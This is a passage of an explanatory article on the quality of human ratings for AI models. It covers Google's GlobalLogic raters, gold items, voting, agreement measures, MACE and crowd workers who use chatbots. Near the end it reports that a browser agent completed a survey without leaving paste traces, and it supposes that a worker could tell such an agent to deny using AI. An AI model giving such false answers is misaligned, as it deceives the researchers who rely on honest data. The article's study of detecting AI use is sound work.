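RiskCueBench also included a small trial of its guidelines. Two undergraduates, one in anthropology and one in computer science, had three hours of training and then labelled 20 videos that experts had already labelled. They matched every yes-or-no label and placed the start and end of the warning within four frames of the experts' marks on average. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that people outside the research team can apply the guidelines reliably. They may well be right, but most people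 can probably tell arson from a harmless scene without three hours of training, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The experiments suggest that practice items work better than longer instructions, at least where someone knows the right answer. For questions of tone or helpfulness, the answer on a practice item is another person's judgment, and an evaluator who improves has learned to predict it. This training is still worth paying for if the client wants thousands of answers judged by one house style.

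### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

Even good training can fail if the job gives raters no opportunity to use it. GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, supplies people who rate Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in its search results. Outlook Business distinguishes an older group of "generalist raters" from the "super raters" who started on Google's AI products in 2023. Super raters needed a master's degree or a PhD, and typically included writers, teachers and people from creative fields, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*.

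Until late 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", such as in coding or maths. TechCrunch then found that GlobalLogic had reversed this rule. Android Authority recounts that raters were told not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". They also had to add a note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of it was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. One contractor objected that passing prompts to someone with more expertise had made the ratings more accurate.

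Google replied that raters do many kinds of work across its products and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. Its statement, as quoted in Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, also calls their feedback "valuable". This defence has some merit, because a rater who knows no cardiology can still notice that an answer about heart drugs is badly organised or ignores half the question. This becomes a problem if that rater's approval of the writing is counted in the same score as a cardiologist's approval of the content. Google could use the notes to separate the two kinds of approval, but it hasn't explained what happens to the notes.

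Time limits have caused more complaints. Ten of Google's raters told the Guardian (Varsha Bansal, 2025) that they worked in isolation from one another, faced ever tighter deadlines and felt they were putting out a product that wasn't safe. One rater in the investigation said the limit had shrunk from 30 minutes a task to 15, for responses of roughly 500 words each. Suppose the task is to compare two such responses. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so halving the limit cuts the time left to check facts and write up the rating by more than half, from 26 minutes to 11.

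These accounts come from ten people among thousands, and they don't establish how many ratings got worse. But a contract worker for another vendor, Appen, made a similar complaint in May 2023, writing to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

Changes to the rules can make scores hard to compare over time, even when raters are careful. Suppose raters can skip answers to hard chemistry questions in November but must score them in December, and Gemini's average score drops. The model may have got worse, or the average may now include hard questions that raters used to skip. A client can find out by having raters rescore a sample of November's answers under December's rules, but that means paying for the same work twice.

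WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train a system to rate Google's answers automatically and replace the raters. Like a reward model, such a system would reproduce the raters' habits, including any they had picked up under time pressure, even after the raters had left. Raters who expect the system to replace them also have less reason to point out its mistakes.

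Even if a score has no direct effect on Gemini, it may still matter a good deal if it is used to train the system that later judges Gemini, or if managers use it to decide which version to release. Google's reply about algorithms doesn't rule out either use.

Many of the most experienced contractors no longer work on the project. More than 200 lost their jobs over about two months in 2025, some after complaining about pay and conditions, and workers said GlobalLogic was hiring at the same time. Two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, alleging they had been fired unfairly. Google spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said the workers "are employees of GlobalLogic or their subcontractors, not Alphabet". GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian.

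## How vendors measure the quality of ratings

A vendor usually has no answer key for the ratings it sells, because a client who already knew the right answers wouldn't need to buy them. The vendor therefore has to check quality indirectly. It can include a few questions it knows the answers to, have several people rate the same item and compare their ratings, or look at how each person works.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that labeling and rating data is a form of measurement, so the usual standards for measurement apply. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. If five evaluators score chatbot answers for helpfulness and all give high marks to long answers, their scores will be very reliable but not valid, because they mostly measure length.

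Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Seven of the ten had calculated agreement between annotators, and only four had compared annotations with known answers. Interviewees often aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect to see it, even when they thought it wasn't the best sign of quality. A vendor that has to convince a client probably faces the same pressure.

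### Gold items

Vendors hide gold items, which are tasks with known answers, among the paid work. An expert usually supplies the answers, and the vendor counts how many gold items each evaluator gets right.

Suppose an evaluator needs at least nine out of ten. Someone who is right on each item with probability p passes with probability

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

An evaluator who is right 75 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of passing, and one who is right 95 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance. As with entry tests, using more items with the same 90 percent pass mark separates the two much better.

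| Pass mark | Evaluator who is right 75% of the time passes | Evaluator who is right 95% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 24% | 91% |
| 18 of 20 | 9% | 92% |
| 45 of 50 | 0.7% | 96% |

Gold items cost money because the vendor pays for ratings it can't sell. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used them as hidden checks for 5 to 10 percent of each job in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. At 5 percent, an evaluator has to finish 200 tasks before the vendor has ten results and 1,000 tasks before it has fifty, and many projects end sooner than that.

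The choice of gold items matters as much as their number. Vendors need items whose answers they can defend, so they tend to pick clear cases. An evaluator who correctly rejects a chatbot's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia has shown that they are paying attention, but not that they would notice a missing exception in a summary of a tax ruling. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that gold items will miss the same errors every time if they don't represent what the client wants to measure.

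The answer key can also be wrong, so that evaluators fail for answering correctly. On questions of tone or warmth, an evaluator may fail only because their taste differs from that of the person who wrote the key.

### Majority voting

Instead of testing each evaluator, a vendor can have several people rate the same answer and keep the majority's verdict. If five evaluators are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

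10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each evaluator is independently right 75 percent of the time, the majority vote of five evaluators is right about 90 percent of the time, and that of three about 84 percent. Five ratings cost the vendor five times as much as one.

The calculation holds only if the evaluators' errors are independent, and evaluators who read the same guidelines can easily make the same mistakes. Suppose the guidelines say that a good answer is "complete", and everyone takes this to mean long. If that misunderstanding causes all of their errors, the five evaluators are wrong on the same 25 comparisons out of every 100. The majority is then right 75 percent of the time, the same as a single evaluator.

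A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. Suppose the misunderstanding leads everyone to the wrong choice on 20 comparisons, and on the other 80 each evaluator is right about 94 percent of the time. Individual accuracy is again 75 percent, but the majority is right on 80 comparisons instead of 90. With a thousand evaluators, the majority would still be right on only 80. On questions that most people get wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If each evaluator has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority vote of five evaluators has a 32 percent chance.

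### Kappa and alpha

If several people have rated the same answers, the vendor can also report how often they agreed, but raw agreement can be misleading. Imagine two raters, A and B, who each accept or reject 100 chatbot answers.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each of them accepts 80 percent of everything, so they would agree often even if neither had read the answers. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, which makes 68 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

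κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

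Alpha has the same scale as kappa but a slightly different definition of chance agreement. For kappa, it is the agreement expected if each rater drew labels at random from their own past labels, while for alpha both raters would draw from one pool of everybody's labels. In the example, the pool contains 160 acceptances and 40 rejections, and alpha is 0.38, practically the same as kappa.

Kappa and alpha diverge when one evaluator is stricter than the other. Suppose A and B judge the same 100 answers. A accepts 90 and B accepts 50, all of which A also accepts. They agree on 60 answers, which gives a kappa of 0.20 and an alpha of 0.05. If the vendor sends each answer to whichever evaluator is free, this difference in strictness is a serious problem, because a model's score will depend on who was working. I'd trust alpha more in that case.

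Alpha also suits crowd work. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that it works with more than two raters, missing ratings, and different kinds of scale. On a crowdtesting project, each evaluator may have seen a different handful of answers. If they score on a five-point scale, alpha can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

#### When nearly every answer gets the same label

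Both measures depend on the mix of answers. Two safety raters who are each right 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently will agree on 82 percent of answers, whatever the mix. But their kappa is 0.64 if half of the answers are unsafe and 0.25 if only 5 percent are. Passonneau and Carpenter use this problem in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* to argue that good data doesn't require high agreement.

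In practice, alpha is often low even when coders agree on most texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists four studies in which coders agreed on more than 85 percent of texts but alpha was below 0.45. In all four, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive.

Raw agreement can also mislead. Two raters who each flag five answers out of 100 as unsafe, and never flag the same one, agree on 90 percent of answers. Their kappa of −0.05 is a much fairer measure of how reliable their flags are. A client buying safety ratings should ask for the table of what each rater accepted and rejected, since neither number is enough without it.

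A vendor that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its ratings look reliable. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand relationships between people, reports an alpha of 0.81 as evidence that its human labels are reliable. For one dimension, where alpha was only 0.64, it cites raw agreement of 86 percent and concludes that these labels are consistent too. That conclusion may be right, but the paper wouldn't have needed a second measure if alpha had been higher.

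#### How much agreement is enough

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's own cut-offs, which are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.67 for data that supports tentative conclusions, with anything lower considered unreliable. These cut-offs are conventions, and other researchers use lower ones.

Small samples add a good deal of uncertainty. In the first example, with 100 answers and a kappa of 0.375, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.6. Passonneau and Carpenter note that such intervals are rarely reported, even though they can be wide enough to include the passing score.

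Agreement also depends on how the raters worked. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, says they should work separately and use only the written instructions. If they are close acquaintances, discuss how to read the instructions or settle doubts by consensus, agreement comes out deceptively high. Vendors that rely on calibration meetings and Slack channels may well get better ratings from such discussion, but high agreement among raters who took part in it is weak evidence that a new panel would reach the same verdicts from the guidelines alone.

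### Estimating each evaluator's accuracy

Kappa and alpha measure agreement across a group, but a vendor also wants to know which of its evaluators to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979) studied a medical version of this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Several doctors had taken the same patient's history, their records differed, and nobody knew the true answer. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the true answers and each doctor's error rate together.

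1. Make a first guess at the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and work out how often each evaluator gives each label when the true label is "safe" and when it is "unsafe".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each label is for every item. Evaluators whose labels say more about the truth now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

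The method is used in the industry. Toloka, a company that sells crowd labour, describes steps 2 and 3 in its software manual page *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*.

Passonneau and Carpenter show with an example how the result can differ from a vote. To adapt their example to safety ratings, suppose 20 percent of all answers are unsafe and three evaluators have rated one answer.

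| Evaluator | Calls an unsafe answer unsafe | Calls a safe answer unsafe | Label for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | unsafe |
| Second | 65% | 30% | unsafe |
| Third | 90% | 20% | safe |

The majority says unsafe. To check this, multiply the starting chance of each possibility by the chance that the three evaluators would respond as they did:

Unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

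Safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The first number is 11 percent of the total, so the answer is probably safe. The first two evaluators often flag safe answers as unsafe, unsafe answers are rare, and the third evaluator seldom misses one.

An evaluator with a strong bias can still be useful under this method. Someone who rejects half of all good answers but almost never accepts a bad one will often disagree with colleagues, but their acceptances are strong evidence that an answer is good. Someone who accepts 90 percent of answers regardless of quality has no effect on the result, because they are as likely to accept a bad answer as a good one.

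#### MACE

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) describes a simpler model called Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE). It gives each evaluator a competence score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that they try on any given item. In the model, an evaluator who tries always gives the true label, and one who doesn't picks a label out of habit, such as the first on the list, regardless of the item. The software then searches for the scores, habits and true labels that best explain the ratings.

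Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that experts had already labeled. The competence scores from its best version correlated with workers' real accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for each worker's raw agreement with the others. The gains in the final labels were smaller. On one task, accuracy rose from 90 percent with majority voting to 93 percent, and on another there was no gain because the majority was nearly always right. A vendor can also add gold items to MACE to give it some true labels to start from.

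Both methods rely entirely on the ratings themselves, apart from any gold items the vendor supplies. If most evaluators share a mistake, both methods will treat it as the true label and give a low score to a careful evaluator who avoids it. MACE also assumes that a person who tries is never wrong. This is a problem for chatbot ratings because the model can't represent someone who reads an answer carefully and honestly disagrees. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't realistic. They made it to keep the model simple, and it did little harm on tasks where nearly everyone who tried got the answer right.

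### Approval scores, timing and human reviewers

A worker's approval score is the share of their past tasks that clients accepted. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how long people stay in the places they tweet from, used only Mechanical Turk workers with scores above 95 percent. Deng and colleagues required a score of 90 percent and at least 500 accepted tasks.

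These scores take little effort to use and probably keep out the worst workers. But a client who accepts everything without checking it raises the scores of careful and careless workers alike. If a client rejects work because it differs from the majority, the workers who gave those answers get lower scores and may lose access to other clients' projects. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that some managers reject large numbers of workers over low agreement and refuse to pay them.

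Timing data can show that somebody didn't read the task. Yu and colleagues set a minimum of five seconds, in which a typical reader gets through about 20 words. That may be enough for a short tweet, but a pair of 500-word chatbot answers would need a minimum of several minutes. A long time is weaker evidence, because the evaluator may have been doing something else. A short time can also result from a tight deadline, like those Google's raters complained about. Neither timing nor approval scores show whether a person or an LLM chose the rating.

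Even several filters together may not ensure accurate ratings. Deng and colleagues' workers had also passed an English test that resembled the real task, and the researchers rejected any submission that failed a hidden check. Three workers judged whether the text supported each sentence in a book summary, and their majority matched the experts' verdict 67.8 percent of the time. This means each worker was right only about 62 percent of the time, unless they tended to make the same mistakes, in which case each could have been right more often.

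#### Reviewers

Some vendors also have a second tier of reviewers check the ratings, as on OpenAI's projects. A third person may settle disagreements between rater and reviewer. This is closer to how a test lead checks bug reports, and a good reviewer can explain a mistake, which a score doesn't do.

Reviewers usually check only a sample of the ratings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ratings are wrong, and reviewers check one rating in ten and catch 80 percent of the errors they see. They will see about ten wrong ratings and correct about eight, leaving about 92 in the data. The review gives the vendor a rough estimate of the error rate but removes few of the errors.

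A reviewer who can see the original rating may simply accept it, especially if it is defensible and the queue is long. Having the reviewer rate the answer without seeing the original rating avoids this but takes longer. Vendors seldom share the results of either kind of review. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had informally checked a sample of annotations by hand to see whether they passed the "sniff test", but their teams didn't publish what they found.

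### Removing workers until the rest agree

Yu and colleagues combined several of these checks in an October 2026 study. Workers saw a tweet with its pictures and the US city its author had tagged. They judged whether the author would stay in that city for less than a day, up to 30 days, or longer, or answered that it was impossible to tell. About 2,500 people took part, and five rated each tweet.

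The researchers threw out about 30 percent of the ratings because workers had failed basic checks or seemed to be clicking at random. They also put each batch of tweets through a loop, which they repeated until alpha reached at least 0.6:

1. Calculate every worker's MACE competence score.
2. Delete all the ratings from the worker with the lowest score.
3. Calculate alpha again from what is left.

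The final alpha averaged 0.68, and each tweet kept an average of 2.5 ratings. If the 30 percent were removed first, 3.5 of the original five ratings per tweet remained, and later filtering removed roughly one more. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, the target of 0.6 counts as unreliable, and 0.68 is just high enough for tentative conclusions.

The loop is flawed because alpha is both its target and the evidence of its success. Hovy and colleagues, whose MACE method Yu and colleagues used, had warned thirteen years earlier that removing the people who agree least with the others will raise agreement however good their work was, with "no natural stopping point" until one person is left. The loop removes people by competence score, not directly by agreement, so alpha needn't rise at every step. But MACE estimates competence from how well people's ratings fit together, so the effect is much the same.

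In one example, five careful evaluators each rate 30 tweets as written by a resident or a visitor. Nine are clearly from residents and nine clearly from visitors, and all five evaluators get these right. The other 12 could be either. Three evaluators assume that people who don't mention travelling live where they are, and the other two assume that people who photograph a place are visiting it.

| Evaluators left | Alpha |
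|---|---|
| All five | 0.52 |
| After removing one of the two dissenters | 0.59 |
| After removing both | 1.00 |

With all five raters, alpha is below the target of 0.6. The two dissenters get the lowest competence scores because they are in the minority on the 12 unclear tweets. Removing them makes agreement perfect, although nobody has changed a rating and the tweets are still unclear. A client who saw only the final figure would think the question was easy.

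With only a few ratings per worker, some people will also match their colleagues by chance, and the loop tends to keep them. The vendor could correct for this by choosing whom to remove based on one half of the tweets and calculating alpha on the other half. That wouldn't bring back the two dissenters, who would disagree on the second half as well. The vendor can only find out whether a new panel would give the same ratings by hiring one.

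#### A mistake that the filter missed

Yu and colleagues also had several AI models label the tweets, which provides a check on the crowd labels that remained after filtering. The two sets of labels matched on only 36 percent of the tweets compared. Given how often each side used each label, chance alone would have produced about 46 percent agreement, so kappa is −0.17.

In the largest group of conflicts, 353 tweets, the crowd estimated a stay of less than a day and the models estimated more than 30 days. Yu and colleagues sided with the models on 266 of these, because the crowd had judged how long the tweeter would be at a particular spot rather than in the city. One tweet was about buying supplies at a church in Tahlequah, Oklahoma. The visit to the church would take an hour or so, but the tweeter probably lived in town.

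A majority vote can't correct this shared misunderstanding, and making workers agree more doesn't remove it. If one worker in five had read the question properly on those tweets, the loop would have counted the correct reading against that worker. The researchers found the conflict only because they had a second set of labels and looked at why the two sets differed.

### Careless work or honest disagreement

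Vendors have good reason to remove some raters. Workers are paid by the task, so some click at random or always pick the same option to finish faster. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied two sets of ratings in which earlier researchers had identified such workers, who made up 15 percent of the raters in one set and 19 percent in the other. At those rates, more than half of all five-person panels would include at least one. Keeping them all adds noise to the ratings the client buys and is unfair to the people who do the work properly.

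Fleisig and colleagues tested whether a low score identifies the right people to remove. They ranked the raters in two datasets by MACE, by average kappa and by a third method, CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. On a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, none of the methods classified people more accurately than removing no one. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 123 people, MACE and kappa helped, but only for the first few removals, and they worked best on the lowest 2 to 4 percent. Removing more than about 5 percent generally moved the average rating away from that of the honest raters.

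They also found out why. These methods work well on people who answer at random, but most of the real spammers gave ratings that looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which made them less random than honest raters. If that answer is the most common one, they get high agreement scores. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the crowd's label was "more than 30 days" for 55 percent of tweets, so a worker who always clicked that option would have matched the crowd more than half the time.

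Fleisig and colleagues could find only two suitable datasets, and both contain opinions, where disagreement is normal. Yu and colleagues asked about something that has a true answer, because the person tweeting either leaves town or doesn't, so dissenters are more likely to be wrong. But the researchers never learned how long anyone had stayed, and they say that for some tweets no single label is clearly correct.

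They may not have needed the loop. After removing the low scorers, they used MACE to weight the remaining workers' ratings. MACE would have given the low scorers little weight anyway, so removing them probably changed the final labels much less than it changed alpha.

Evidence from outside the ratings can separate the two groups much better:

- Careless people get clear gold items wrong, and honest dissenters get them right. In the example of the 30 tweets, the two dissenters made no mistakes on the 18 clear ones.
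- Careless people tend to rush, or to give the same answer to everything.
- Honest dissenters often agree with one another. If the same two people part from the majority on the same kind of tweet, they are probably following a rule of their own.
- A dissenter can give a reason. Asking for one sentence on a few disputed items costs little, and the reason may reveal a hole in the guidelines.

Yu and colleagues' first round of removals, for failed checks and random clicking, was of this kind and is easy to defend. The loop that followed used only the ratings.

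#### Why evaluators disagree

Harvey and colleagues list five causes of bad annotations, and removing annotators is a sensible response to only two of them. The five causes are below, with examples from a task like Yu and colleagues'.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A worker doesn't read the tweet | Give feedback, retrain or remove the worker |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether a day trip interrupts a stay | Rewrite the instructions |
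| Impossibility | Nothing in the tweet shows whether its author lives there | Drop the tweet or supply more information |
| Subjectivity | Workers have different assumptions about how people travel | Decide whether the client wants one rule or the range of views |
| Identity | The client wanted a person's judgment, and an LLM supplied it | Remove the worker |

The last two rows need judgment. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions for subjective tasks, which works if the client wants a house style. But if the client wants to know what the public thinks of an answer, instructions that make everyone agree will remove the differences of opinion it is paying to measure.

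Many items in Yu and colleagues' data seem to have been impossible to label. Of the 697 tweets on which the crowd and the models disagreed, the researchers discarded 410 because they couldn't tell what the author meant or whether the author was a local. Yet fewer than 1 percent of tweets ended up labeled "cannot determine." Workers may have been overconfident, or they may have worried that a client would reject too many such answers. A vendor that wants workers to admit they don't know has to make clear that it will still pay them.

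Vendors can also check quality by showing evaluators some of the same items again a few weeks later. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict their first answer, while someone with a settled view will repeat it. This costs no more than any other repeated rating and needs no answer key, but Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported doing it. There is no agreed interval between the two ratings. If it is too short, people remember what they said, and if it is too long, they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Vendors would also still need some gold items to catch anyone who always clicks the first option, since that person's answers are perfectly consistent.

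## Evaluators who use AI, guess or sabotage

Besides choosing between answers, evaluators often have to criticise an answer, explain a preference or draft a better reply, and a chatbot can do any of these in seconds. Evaluators paid a fixed sum per task earn more by using one. Those paid by the hour may use one because they have a tight time limit, are writing in a second language or are bored. One contractor who lost a job on an OpenAI project for using AI told Cox of 404 Media, "I just needed a little boost," and said the work had brought no joy.

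The developer is paying to learn what a person thinks of an answer. Text from a chatbot doesn't show that, even though it may well read better than anything the evaluator would have written, and the developer could ask a chatbot itself for a fraction of the price. In RLHF, the reward model would learn to predict the chatbot's choices, so training would push the developer's model towards those choices while the developer believed it was following people's preferences.

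Evaluators who use AI also tend to make the same mistakes, because most of them probably use one of a few popular chatbots. If five people each ask ChatGPT which answer is better, the vendor gets something close to one opinion counted five times, and their agreement raises kappa and alpha.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how closely people follow a model's suggestions. Crowd workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, with five people per excerpt. Some workers saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested, and a control group didn't. In the control group, a majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's tags. Among workers who saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the page displayed them. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five people chose rose from 8 to 38 percent when the page had already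 highlighted them.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels on a scale from 0 to 1, penalising both wrong and missed tags. The same model scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions. A vendor's evaluators could inflate a model's score in the same way if they secretly consulted it while grading. An ordinary attention check probably wouldn't reveal this, because the people with suggestions failed simple comprehension questions no more often than the others. Those with suggestions also felt more confident, but they worked no faster.

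### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI for their work. Cox, who spoke to three of them and obtained internal documents, reported on 22 September 2026 that several had lost their jobs for doing so. The ban also applies to reviewers, who can't use Grammarly or AI translation even to write their comments.

Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because, in the words of one internal document, "They are not reliable." Instead, they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work that arrives very quickly. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not rely on a single clue.

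One contractor said that vendors let people go for AI use "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." We can't infer the rate from this, because fifty dismissals might seem like "tons" to a colleague but would be half a percent of ten thousand people. The number caught also depends on how closely reviewers check.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said its contracts "strictly prohibit" using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor didn't explain what counts as confirmation, and punctuation that seems AI-written to a reviewer isn't proof. OpenAI declined to comment, Cox reports.

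Spam submitted to Scale AI's programme for Google in 2023 and 2024 included "GPT-generated thought processes", according to Futurism, and many of the spammers still got paid.

### How common AI use is

The best-known early estimate of AI use by crowd workers dates from June 2023. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a small model to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It classified 15 of them (33 percent) as machine-made at a stricter threshold and 21 (46 percent) at a looser one. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths. The task was also close to ideal for a chatbot, and the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

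*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the task a few weeks later with 161 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third had used AI. The AI-made summaries were better by one measure, keeping 40 percent of the essential keywords compared with 31 percent for the human ones. They were also much more similar to each other, which a reviewer reading them one at a time wouldn't have noticed.

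Later figures vary far more. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It classed people as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI, copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted at least once per open question.

| Platform | Condition | People | Suspected AI users |
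|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten-minute survey | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | Five-minute survey with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five-minute survey with pasting blocked | 51 | at least 27.5%, by a different method |

Only four people make up the 8 percent, so the differences within Prolific may be due to chance. The gap between the platforms is far too large for that. Everyone had an approval score above 98 percent, so a high score was clearly little protection on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of participants in the first Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that a few people were running many accounts. If so, the 84 percent partly reflects organised fraud and not the habits of ordinary workers. Xu and Malkin also had no way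 to confirm who had really used AI. (Prolific has studied AI-completed surveys itself, but it has a commercial interest in the answer.)

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 155 who responded, 100 had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. This doesn't show how many answers involved AI, because a researcher who noticed one counts the same as a researcher who noticed hundreds. The share was higher, at 60 percent, among researchers with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed it. But researchers who worry about AI use were probably more likely to respond, which would inflate the share. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

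### From written answers to ratings

These studies counted AI use in writing, but evaluators only have to click to give a preference rating. To get a chatbot's opinion on two 500-word answers, an evaluator has to copy the prompt and both answers, wait, and read the reply, whereas picking an answer without reading takes a second. Evaluators who want to save effort may therefore guess the rating and use the chatbot only for the written explanation.

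Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to test whether people had read a paragraph. All three chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67 percent of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91 percent of everyone else. Many of the suspected AI users had probably pasted in the written answers and clicked through the rest. On a rating project, someone who did this would submit a random choice with a fluent justification, since a chatbot can argue for either answer. A reviewer who read only the justification would approve it.

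Pay and supervision differ too. The five-minute drone survey paid $1.25, or $15 an hour, less than a third of the rate reported for Project Lily. An evaluator on Project Lily therefore has much more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain from a job they can't do properly. It isn't clear which matters more, and none of these studies measured AI use in preference ratings.

Checking agreement may not reveal AI use either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, LLMs agreed with human coders about as closely as the coders agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less. A vendor that ranks its evaluators by how well they match experts could reward those who copy from a chatbot.

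### What gives AI use away

For written work, pasting is the most useful sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's main conditions, pasting and self-reports together identified everyone the researchers suspected after reviewing the responses by hand. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", which comes from a pop-up on the chatbot's page, and deleted it before submitting. But 31 percent of participants copied or pasted something at least once, and some of them may only have looked up a word or moved a sentence, so a single paste doesn't prove that someone used AI.

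Speed is a less reliable sign of AI use, although OpenAI's reviewers consider it. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, so did 64 percent of the researchers who had noticed AI use. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, people who admitted using AI were 22 percent faster. A vendor that checks only the fastest workers will miss anyone who edits the chatbot's text or leaves the task open for a while.

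Writing style can reveal AI use reasonably well if workers don't try to disguise it. Two people read the responses to Xu and Malkin's survey and judged which were AI-written. The pasting and self-report checks had also flagged 80 percent of the participants these readers suspected. When the survey asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and many chose a friend or relative. Questions like this stop working once workers hear about them.

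Automatic detectors have done worse on unfamiliar material. Veselovsky and colleagues gave GPTZero ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it detected six. Their own model correctly classified at least 97 percent of test summaries, but they had trained it on that exact task, using human summaries written before ChatGPT. A vendor starting a new project today has no human responses from that period to train a detector on.

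Few workers who use AI admit it. In the Prolific experiments on summaries, only 11 of the 31 workers caught by strict checks admitted using AI. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using it, including the few whose pasting looked suspicious.

AI agents that operate a web browser may make pasting a much less useful clue that a worker used AI. When Xu and Malkin tried three of them in February 2026, Claude's agent filled in the survey without triggering any of the usual signs of pasting or typing. Gemini's agent refused to take part. In 61 of the 63 surveys that the Claude and Perplexity agents completed, the agent answered that it had used AI. A worker who wanted to hide AI use could presumably tell the agent to answer no.

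### Checking ratings that contain no text

Writing style and pasting can't reveal AI use when the evaluator only clicks. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed a statistical check for this case in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The client has an LLM rate the same comparisons, then scores each evaluator as follows.

1. Group the comparisons by the LLM's choice, so that all those where it chose A are together.
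2. Within each group, count how often the evaluator agrees with a colleague on the same comparison.
3. Subtract how often the evaluator's choice on one comparison matches the colleague's choice on a different one.
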